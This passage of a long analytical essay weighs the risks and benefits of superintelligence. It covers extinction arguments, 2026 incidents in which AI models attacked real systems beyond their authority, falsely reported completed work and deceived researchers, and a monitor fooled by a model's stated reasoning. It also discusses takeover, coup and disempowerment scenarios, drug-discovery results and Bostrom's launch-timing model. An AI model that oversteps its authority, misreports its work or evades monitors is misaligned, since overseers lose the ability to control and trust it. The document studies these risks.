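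Defenders of the thesis can accept that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals. When people do this, they judge one goal by other things they care about. A system that cared only about theorems would notice that giving up this goal would lead to fewer theorems, so it would keep it. Understanding ethics does not guarantee good behaviour either, since a good con artist understands how the victims will feel. The objection succeeds only if moral knowledge would motivate any rational being that had it, which philosophers still dispute. Even then, an impartial superintelligence might conclude that the resources humans use could support more happiness in other minds.

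The thesis concerns which minds are possible and does not establish which ones developers are likely to build. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful and honest. This might make decent aims likely, even though terrible ones remain possible.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would almost certainly kill everyone on Earth. They call for a worldwide halt, during which people might augment human intelligence.

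Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them in detail, so nobody can read a system's aims from its numbers. Training on hard tasks favours systems that keep steering towards a result when something gets in the way, and they call this wanting, whether or not the system feels anything. They expect these wants to match the training target only loosely. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and one result was a taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors find energy-rich food. People now satisfy that taste with the sweetener sucralose, which provides almost no energy. A system trained to please its users might likewise end up preferring something that has little to do with pleasing them, once it had the power to get it.

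Yudkowsky and Soares next claim that almost none of these strange preferences would be best satisfied by keeping people alive and free. Humans could build a rival superintelligence, and they need a planet that the machines would want for other purposes. If the machines kept adding power plants and factories, waste heat alone could eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. They point out that someone playing a top chess engine can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

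Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would get only one try. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. The two compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

Critics have challenged several of these steps. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2025 that evolution is a poor model for AI training. Developers can test a system in thousands of invented situations, look at some of its inner workings and train it again, while evolution involved no inspection and no foresight about new surroundings. Dog breeders could see the results of their breeding, and they produced fairly gentle animals. The criticism weakens the analogy considerably, but an advanced AI might become better than its developers at working out what they are looking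 for, which dogs never did with their breeders.

MacAskill also argued that an AI with imperfect aims would not necessarily attempt a takeover. A cautious system might prefer a modest but safe bargain with humans to a gamble on getting everything. This argument is less reassuring once humans are too weak to make the gamble risky.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that a superintelligence might spare humanity if it cared about people even slightly, because it would give up so little by doing so. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a billionaire with $170 billion will not give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally tiny share of his fortune. This is a good answer if the system does not care about people at all, but it does not show that training would leave the system without the slight concern Christiano suggests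 it might have.

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, argued that the claim that people get only one try depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book does not adequately defend. If systems improve gradually, developers can learn from failures that fall short of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that there will still be a first system able to defeat humanity. That is true, but it matters a great deal how much more capable that system is than the last one people tested safely.

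The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was far less certain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
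| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These figures multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% the following year. The first two figures now look too low, and setting both to 100% while keeping the others gives about 10%. Yudkowsky has long complained that dividing a prediction into many stages produces misleadingly small totals, because people hesitate to put any stage close to 100%. The complaint is reasonable, but to be nearly certain of extinction, he must be nearly certain of every step it requires. The critics have given good reasons to doubt at least one step, that an AI with imperfect aims would kill everyone.

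### What AI models did in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic identified two faults: the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they recklessly continued the task when this could cause harm.

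In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs, it still usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. A third model stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but kept going in most reruns.

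This is a modest version of what the misalignment argument predicts. To complete its task, Mythos 5 tried to obtain resources that nobody had given it, and it needed no goal beyond that task to cause harm. Anthropic had not intended this, and its checks before release had not shown that the problem was so severe. One of the company's newer monitoring systems would also have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's stated reasoning that nothing was real. That weakens MacAskill's point about inspection, at least for the tools of 2026.

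Other findings limit what can be concluded from the incidents. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. The models were told to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the usual safeguards, so the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

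More than one company has had this problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Meta has reported that its models also escaped closed test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a newspaper report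 that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents had entered US and Australian government websites, but IANS notes that nothing in the reports links those incidents to this model.

False reports of completed work are especially worrying because people can correct only the mistakes they know about. In this case, OpenAI found the problem and held the model back. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that catching a weaker system proves little about whether people could catch a superintelligence. They would have a point, but if they never count successes with weaker systems as evidence against their view, they should not give much weight to failures with those systems as evidence for it.

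Better evidence would come from methods that correctly predict how the next, more capable generation of models will behave. Anthropic's checks did not correctly predict how Mythos 5 would behave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, describes rigorous, evidence-based arguments for safety as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it will be to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power. The year's incidents support the claim that training can produce unintended and harmful behaviour, but they provide much less support for the claims that a superintelligence would want humanity dead or that nobody could stop it.

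### Rivalry that makes restraint costly

Vinge doubted that anyone could slow or stop development, even if the technology proved this hard to control. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures "someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

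The behaviour of AI companies gives this some support. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war while aggressively developing the technology.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if two companies both hurry, 8% if only one does and 2% if neither does. A company that slows down alone reduces the risk by two percentage points and gives up any lead it has. If both slow down, the risk falls by eight points and neither gains on the other. Each might therefore prefer a joint slowdown but keep racing because it cannot trust the other to slow down too.

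This makes restraint difficult but not impossible. Governments could verify an agreement partly by tracking advanced chips, which only a few companies can manufacture. Some restraint has also happened without a treaty. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 until it had more safeguards, NPR reports. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down and called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). A leading company can evidently give up some speed, but a harder test of Vinge's claim is whether it would keep doing so while a rival overtook it.

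### Seizure of power by a few people

A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be dangerous in the wrong hands. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check if they obeyed whoever was in charge.

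*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize power. A head of government might replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person, or someone at an AI company might secretly build such loyalty into its systems. If those systems then designed their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without anyone noticing. An intelligence explosion would increase the danger, because a company a few months ahead might briefly have abilities that no government or rival could match.

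Measures against one danger can make another worse. A single international project would reduce the pressure to race but would concentrate enormous power. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, presents competition as a way to prevent such concentration. The point is sound, though OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in it. Similarly, training AI to obey its operators reduces the risk of a machine takeover but makes the AI more useful to a tyrant. Systems that refused to help with a coup would be safer in this respect, if their developers could get them to recognise one.

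### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without a coup or an AI rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of this work, institutions would have less reason to respond to human needs, even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

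Each step toward displacing humanity could look sensible. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one with faster and cheaper AI managers. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' consent, as some oil-rich states already do. Companies and governments could then use their growing influence to change the laws that protected everyone else. Vinge mentions Drexler's remark, made about another powerful technology, that governments might decide they no longer need citizens.

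People would still have votes and property at first, and they could use AI advisers to defend both. Retired people already have a great deal of political influence without working, but their pensions depend on laws that other people enforce. It is uncertain how long such protections would last if hardly anyone's work mattered. A gradual process would leave time to notice the problem and respond, but there may be no single event alarming enough to make people act together.

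### Extinction and survival without power

Extinction is only one possible result of losing control. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone to remove a threat or as a side effect of using the planet, or it might keep some people alive out of slight concern or curiosity. If a human dictator seized power, survivors would be more likely, because the dictator would probably want subjects. If people lost influence gradually, their survival would depend on whether they could still secure food, energy and land.

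If humans lost power, their lives could range from comfortable to horrifying. Gorillas survive today largely because humans choose to protect them, and they have no say in whether this continues. Vinge, thinking of the different ways people treat animals, imagined minds of human ability working as components of larger machines, some so single-minded that people of his time would have considered them mentally ill. He thought these minds could be the closest thing left to humanity, though they might not be biological humans.

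Vinge also cited I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. A superintelligence might follow the rule if it expected to meet something more powerful than itself. Vinge liked the idea but admitted it was hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it.

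## How a singularity could relieve disease, ageing and want

The same planning and research ability that would make a misaligned AI dangerous would make a well-behaved one extremely useful. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and can direct laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

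He does not expect it to transform the world within days, because experiments and construction would still take time. His forecast therefore requires only cheap, plentiful AI that is somewhat better than the best human scientists, not a full intelligence explosion.

### What would still hold research back

Amodei asks what would become scarce if intelligence were abundant, comparing the situation to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells and animals would still take time to grow. Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their existing theories, and greater intelligence would not supply it. Chaotic systems would still be unpredictable beyond a certain point, and laws, habits and the limits of physics would still constrain what could be done.

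The balance varies by field. In drug discovery, choosing a target protein and designing a molecule to act on it are mostly thinking, but trials in people take time however clever the designer is. In materials research, AI could propose thousands of battery chemistries in an afternoon, but someone would then have to make the promising ones and charge them repeatedly to see how long they last.

Design is a smaller part of the work in energy. A new nuclear power station also needs a site, a licence and years of construction. Amodei thinks nuclear power works well but that regulation and misplaced fears have held it back. Planning comes closest to pure thought, at least for a well-defined problem such as routing vaccine deliveries. Planning a whole economy also depends on knowing what millions of people want and on their cooperation. Amodei doubts that AI could do this, and thinks governments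 should not hand economic policy over to it even if it could.

Some of these limits could loosen over time. AI might develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or find ways to run clinical trials with less bureaucracy. But scientists would have to check each new test against the slower experiments it would replace before they could trust it, so the first gains would come more slowly than later ones.

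### One drug from idea to patient

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, Insilico went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that this figure comes from the industry itself.

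*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that the first trial in healthy volunteers began in 2022, about 30 months after Insilico identified the target. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the next trial, in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. A larger trial, with about 320 patients and a year of treatment, started in September 2026.

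| Stage | Time for rentosertib | What sets the pace | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | About 18 months | Thinking, then laboratory tests | Yes, a great deal |
| Remaining laboratory and animal tests | About 12 months | Growth of cells and animals | Partly, with robots and better models |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials, with gaps between them | 2022 to 2026 | Recruiting patients and observing them | A little, unless the drug works very well |
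| Phase 3 trial | 2026 to about 2029 | A year of treatment for each patient | A little, unless the drug works very well |
| Review by regulators | Until about 2030, if all goes well | Law and caution | Partly, with better paperwork |

The whole process would take about ten years. AI seems to have saved between one and a half and three and a half years at the start, which matters to patients with a deadly disease. But choosing the target and designing the molecule instantly would have saved Insilico only another 18 months. This is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Any much larger saving has to come from the trials.

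Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so under standard assumptions researchers need about 390 patients in each group to detect a small effect, but only about 25 to detect one four times as large. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious. By Amodei's count, they approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

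The virus was spreading fast, so researchers in the vaccine trials soon had enough infections to compare the groups. Most trials lack this advantage, and researchers studying a slow disease must wait longer for enough cases. A powerful drug can also have rare side effects. If one person in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, however well the drug works.

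AI could help more by reducing failures. About 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3, according to US Food and Drug Administration figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI. Only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. If better predictions doubled the pass rates in the last two phases, four times as many would succeed, even if no trial ran any faster.

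### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He observes that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Many are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see they could use it to edit genes.

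The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because the delay is obvious only now that the idea has worked, and nobody counts the other oddities of bacteria that had no use. Millions of AI researchers might be able to search through all of them, but they would still need experiments to tell which were useful. New tools also do not guarantee new treatments. Thorstad cites a steep fall in drug approvals per dollar from the 1950s to the 2000s, a period when biologists were learning to read and copy DNA.

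Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. But he thinks AI could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases within the 5 to 10 years, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness.

Two of his predictions go beyond the trends he uses to support them. One is his suggestion that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, but at that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years.

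Amodei also expects human lifespan to double to about 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. Most of that earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would need different methods, but this makes the trend weak evidence for whether those methods will work. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, which is better evidence. Nick Bostrom derives a much longer human lifespan of 1,400 years by assuming that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

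It is too early to judge the forecast, because the period it covers begins only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. Current systems meet part of his definition, since they can prove unsolved theorems, but the models Owen and Bye tested could not match a recent human invention in AI research. Results from 2026 can still show where AI is already helping.

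### What AI had achieved by December 2026

No AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. A decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The drug clearly works, but how much credit AI deserves is disputable. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

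Success rates across many drugs would be better evidence than one drug. *Redefining drug discovery* cites an analysis in which 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded (88%), and compares this with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. The advantage is smaller against the US regulator's figure of 70%, and could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 24 runs from about 68% to 97%. In Phase 2, about 40% of a smaller group succeeded, not far above the usual 33%.

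This pattern would make sense if AI were better at designing molecules than at understanding disease. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug, while Phase 2 tests whether it works. A well-designed molecule will still fail if it blocks a protein that has little to do with the illness. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several setbacks, including a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals that showed limited efficacy.

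AI might help patients sooner through diagnosis, because diagnosis needs no new drug. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on simulated cases. The system could ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results came in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results.

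| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency result matters more for public health, because few patients have an illness unusual enough to appear in a medical journal. A system that accurate could be valuable wherever doctors are scarce. However, the physicians worked alone, whereas hospitals usually give very hard cases to specialists or teams. The study also did not measure whether anyone received better treatment or lived longer. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at a Boston hospital but has not given a start date.

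Mathematics, which is almost entirely thinking, shows what can happen in such work. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI.

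These proofs are strong evidence that cheap research ability can produce new knowledge, including some that people had failed to find for over a century. They are much weaker evidence about medicine, because a computer can check a formal proof but can't establish that a drug works without tests in patients.

There is no evidence yet that AI-discovered drugs have lowered death rates, because doctors cannot prescribe them outside trials. The late-stage candidates treat particular diseases, such as scarred lungs, psoriasis and asthma, rather than ageing itself. Testing a drug against ageing would be slow. If 2% of a group of older people would die each year without the drug, and the drug cut that rate by a fifth, researchers would need to follow about 7,300 people for five years to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

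Amodei therefore thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would show within months whether a drug was working. The marker would have to track ageing itself, because a drug could change a blood test without slowing ageing, just as dyeing grey hair does not make anyone younger. To find out whether a marker was reliable, scientists would have to wait and see whether people whose markers improved lived longer.

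### Protection against pandemics and war

A superintelligence might also make other catastrophes less likely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that an aligned superintelligence could advise leaders on the consequences of major decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. He adds that humanity would not be safe without it, because other powerful technologies seem likely to increase the risk of extinction.

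Skeptics can reply that AI may increase the danger first. Bostrom mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If so, faster growth could improve the chance of survival by shortening this period, even if it made the period more dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from pandemics and war is 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century, and that AI first triples the annual risk and then cuts it to a tenth of its original level.

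- If the dangerous period lasts 10 years, the risk over the century falls to about 8%.
- If it lasts 40 years, the risk rises to about 22%.

A 10% chance that the AI caused a catastrophe would bring the total risk in the 10-year case to about 17%, cancelling nearly all of the gain. The protective argument therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk from the AI is much lower than 10%.

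Pandemics are a hard case because defenders face more slow steps than attackers. AI could help defenders design a vaccine in days, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. An attacker also needs laboratory work, but not approval or factories, and the virus spreads by itself. LeCun expects defences to keep up, but that is little reassurance if the vaccine arrives after a large part of the population has died. Defenders would do better to prepare measures beforehand, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks, which work against many diseases.

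Amodei is much less hopeful about peace than about medicine. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, since both sides of a conflict can use it and it could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain a clear military lead and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition. Such a lead might deter attacks, but the period while the coalition was building it might be especially dangerous, because a rival that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to strike while it still could.

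### Who would receive the benefits

Many people still lack treatments that already exist. Cheap drugs cure most cases of malaria, yet the disease kills around 600,000 people a year. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI mainly helped the rich world.

He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Treatments that are simple to deliver would spread more easily. Health workers can give a single-dose vaccine in a village without a clinic, and a diagnostic program costs little to copy, but a therapy that requires doctors to remove and reprogram a patient's cells needs a modern hospital. The poorest people would gain sooner if researchers, or the governments and charities that fund them, aimed for the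 simpler treatments.

Amodei is less confident about ending poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20% a year, twice the rate of the most successful East Asian economies in the late twentieth century. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Even if the population did not grow, an income of $2,000 per person would reach only about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400, roughly China's level, after ten. Matching present American incomes would take about 20 years.

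The East Asian example also has a weakness, which Amodei partly acknowledges. Those countries grew by exporting manufactured goods, and low wages helped them compete. If robots made the same goods more cheaply in rich countries, poor countries might lose this way of catching up. They would still benefit from cheaper medicine, energy and advice, but they would need something else to sell, or a share of the profits from AI.

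Within rich countries, Amodei expects competition to lower prices and voters to demand access to treatments that greatly improve their lives. Both have happened before with medicines and phones. But voters can get what they demand only while governments depend on them, and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment gives reasons to think AI could weaken that dependence. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer spread the gains either. Most people would share in them only if they owned part of the AI economy or if governments taxed it and paid them an income. They would find it easier to secure either while employers still needed their work.

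## Weighing the risk of extinction against the lives that could be saved

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths if it went well, or kill everyone if it went wrong. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that comparing its development to Russian roulette overlooks the deaths it might prevent. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live only a few more months without surgery. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the risks, how good the extra years would be, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

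Bostrom judges the choice only by its effects on people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count as well. He claims only that the person-affecting view deserves some weight and that its consequences are worth working out, not that it is correct.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that they will have 1,400, at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. The average life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if

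x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A general version allows for changes in the quality of life. If people face the same chance of dying every year, their life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0).

- m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, here 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
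- q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life without superintelligence and after a successful launch.

If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. The limit depends much more on how long people would live. If a successful launch added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Most published estimates of the risk are below both limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability of catastrophe in 2023, and Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Some of these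 figures include disasters that people would survive, so they may overstate x. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction, and puts the risk at 99%, for example, would refuse to launch even by this test.

The 97% figure does not mean a 96% risk is acceptable, as Bostrom has said in reply to critics. With a 96% risk, the average life expectancy would be 56 years, but everyone would almost certainly die at once. The test also leaves out the option most advocates of caution prefer, which is to build superintelligence later, when it is safer.

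### How long to wait

A patient who expects surgery to improve might postpone the operation, at the risk of dying first. To describe this, suppose that the chance of catastrophe starts at p0 and that safety research reduces it at a continuous rate k, so that after t years it is p = p0 e^(−kt). Expected life-years for a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) (1 − p)/m1.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Taking the derivative shows that waiting longer raises E(t) as long as

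m1 + kp > m0 (1 − p).

On the left, kp is the yearly fall in the risk, and m1 is the small value of living another ordinary year first. The right side is the yearly loss from people who die before a launch that would have saved them. The two sides are equal at the launch threshold

p* = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0).

People should wait until the risk has fallen to p*, which takes ln(p0/p*)/k years, or launch immediately if the risk is already lower. Appendix A of Bostrom's paper gives the same launch time, with r in place of k. If safety research achieves nothing, k is 0 and the threshold is 97%, as in the simple test.

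Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, so that k is −ln(0.8), or about 0.223. The threshold is then about 9.8%, and the risk reaches it after 7.3 years. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the deaths during that year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
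|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Very slow progress makes it pointless unless the risk is extreme, because most people now alive would die before the risk fell much. (The 31-year figure follows from the formula. Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years, an error that a reader pointed out.)

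However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real number, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the population, because most people die in old age. The decision whether to wait one more year depends on how many people would die in that year. With a death rate of 0.75%, the threshold in the example falls to about 3% and the wait grows from 7.3 years to nearly 13. The correct wait is slightly shorter, since the present population would age during it, but still much longer than Bostrom's.

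Medical progress without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting in the same way. If better medicine halved the ordinary death rate from 2.5% to 1.25%, the threshold in the example would be 5% and the wait about 10.3 years. Bostrom considers a larger change, in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait than during a 10-year wait now. A commenter on the paper objected that he never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could change his conclusion considerably. The slow pace of drug trials suggests that such progress would not come quickly, but a narrower AI system that helped to slow ageing would make it much less urgent to gamble on superintelligence.

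### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst-off

Bostrom then adds several complications. In the table below, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last column applies his formulas to a case where waiting never makes a launch safer.

| Assumption | Best wait | Highest risk worth taking if waiting brings no safety |
|---|---|---|
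| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 97% |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 44% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 72% |
| People are moderately averse to risk | 8.4 years | 61% |

Discounting lowers the limit so much because it gives distant centuries little weight. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. Bostrom presents the delays as fairly stable across his models, and in many cases they are, but the 97% figure varies. People dispute whether anyone should discount their own distant future, since a year of happiness in 2300 would presumably feel as good as one now.

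Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, because most people are risk-averse. Bostrom takes his measure of this risk aversion from health economics research on how people value different lengths of life. These studies are a reasonable guide to whether someone would risk surgery for another ten years, but a much weaker guide to choices involving centuries, because nobody has faced such a choice.

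People's interests also conflict in ways that the averages don't show. In the example where the risk falls by 20% a year, an 80-year-old with eight years left to live would do best to wait only about 18 months. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, and so would lose almost nothing by waiting many years. People in pain or poverty would also have less to lose from a launch and more to gain if it succeeded.

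Many philosophers and economists think policy should give extra weight to the worst-off. The old, sick and poor would generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving them priority shortens the best time to wait before launching. This conclusion could change if a full life lasted about 70 years and later years added little, because the young would then have the strongest claim and would lose most from a failed launch. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health.

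His reply is convincing about the value of a longer healthy life. The argument that the worst-off should have priority is weaker, because it depends on them receiving the treatments. People who cannot get malaria drugs today have reason to doubt that they would be among the first to get treatments that reverse ageing.

### A short pause near the end

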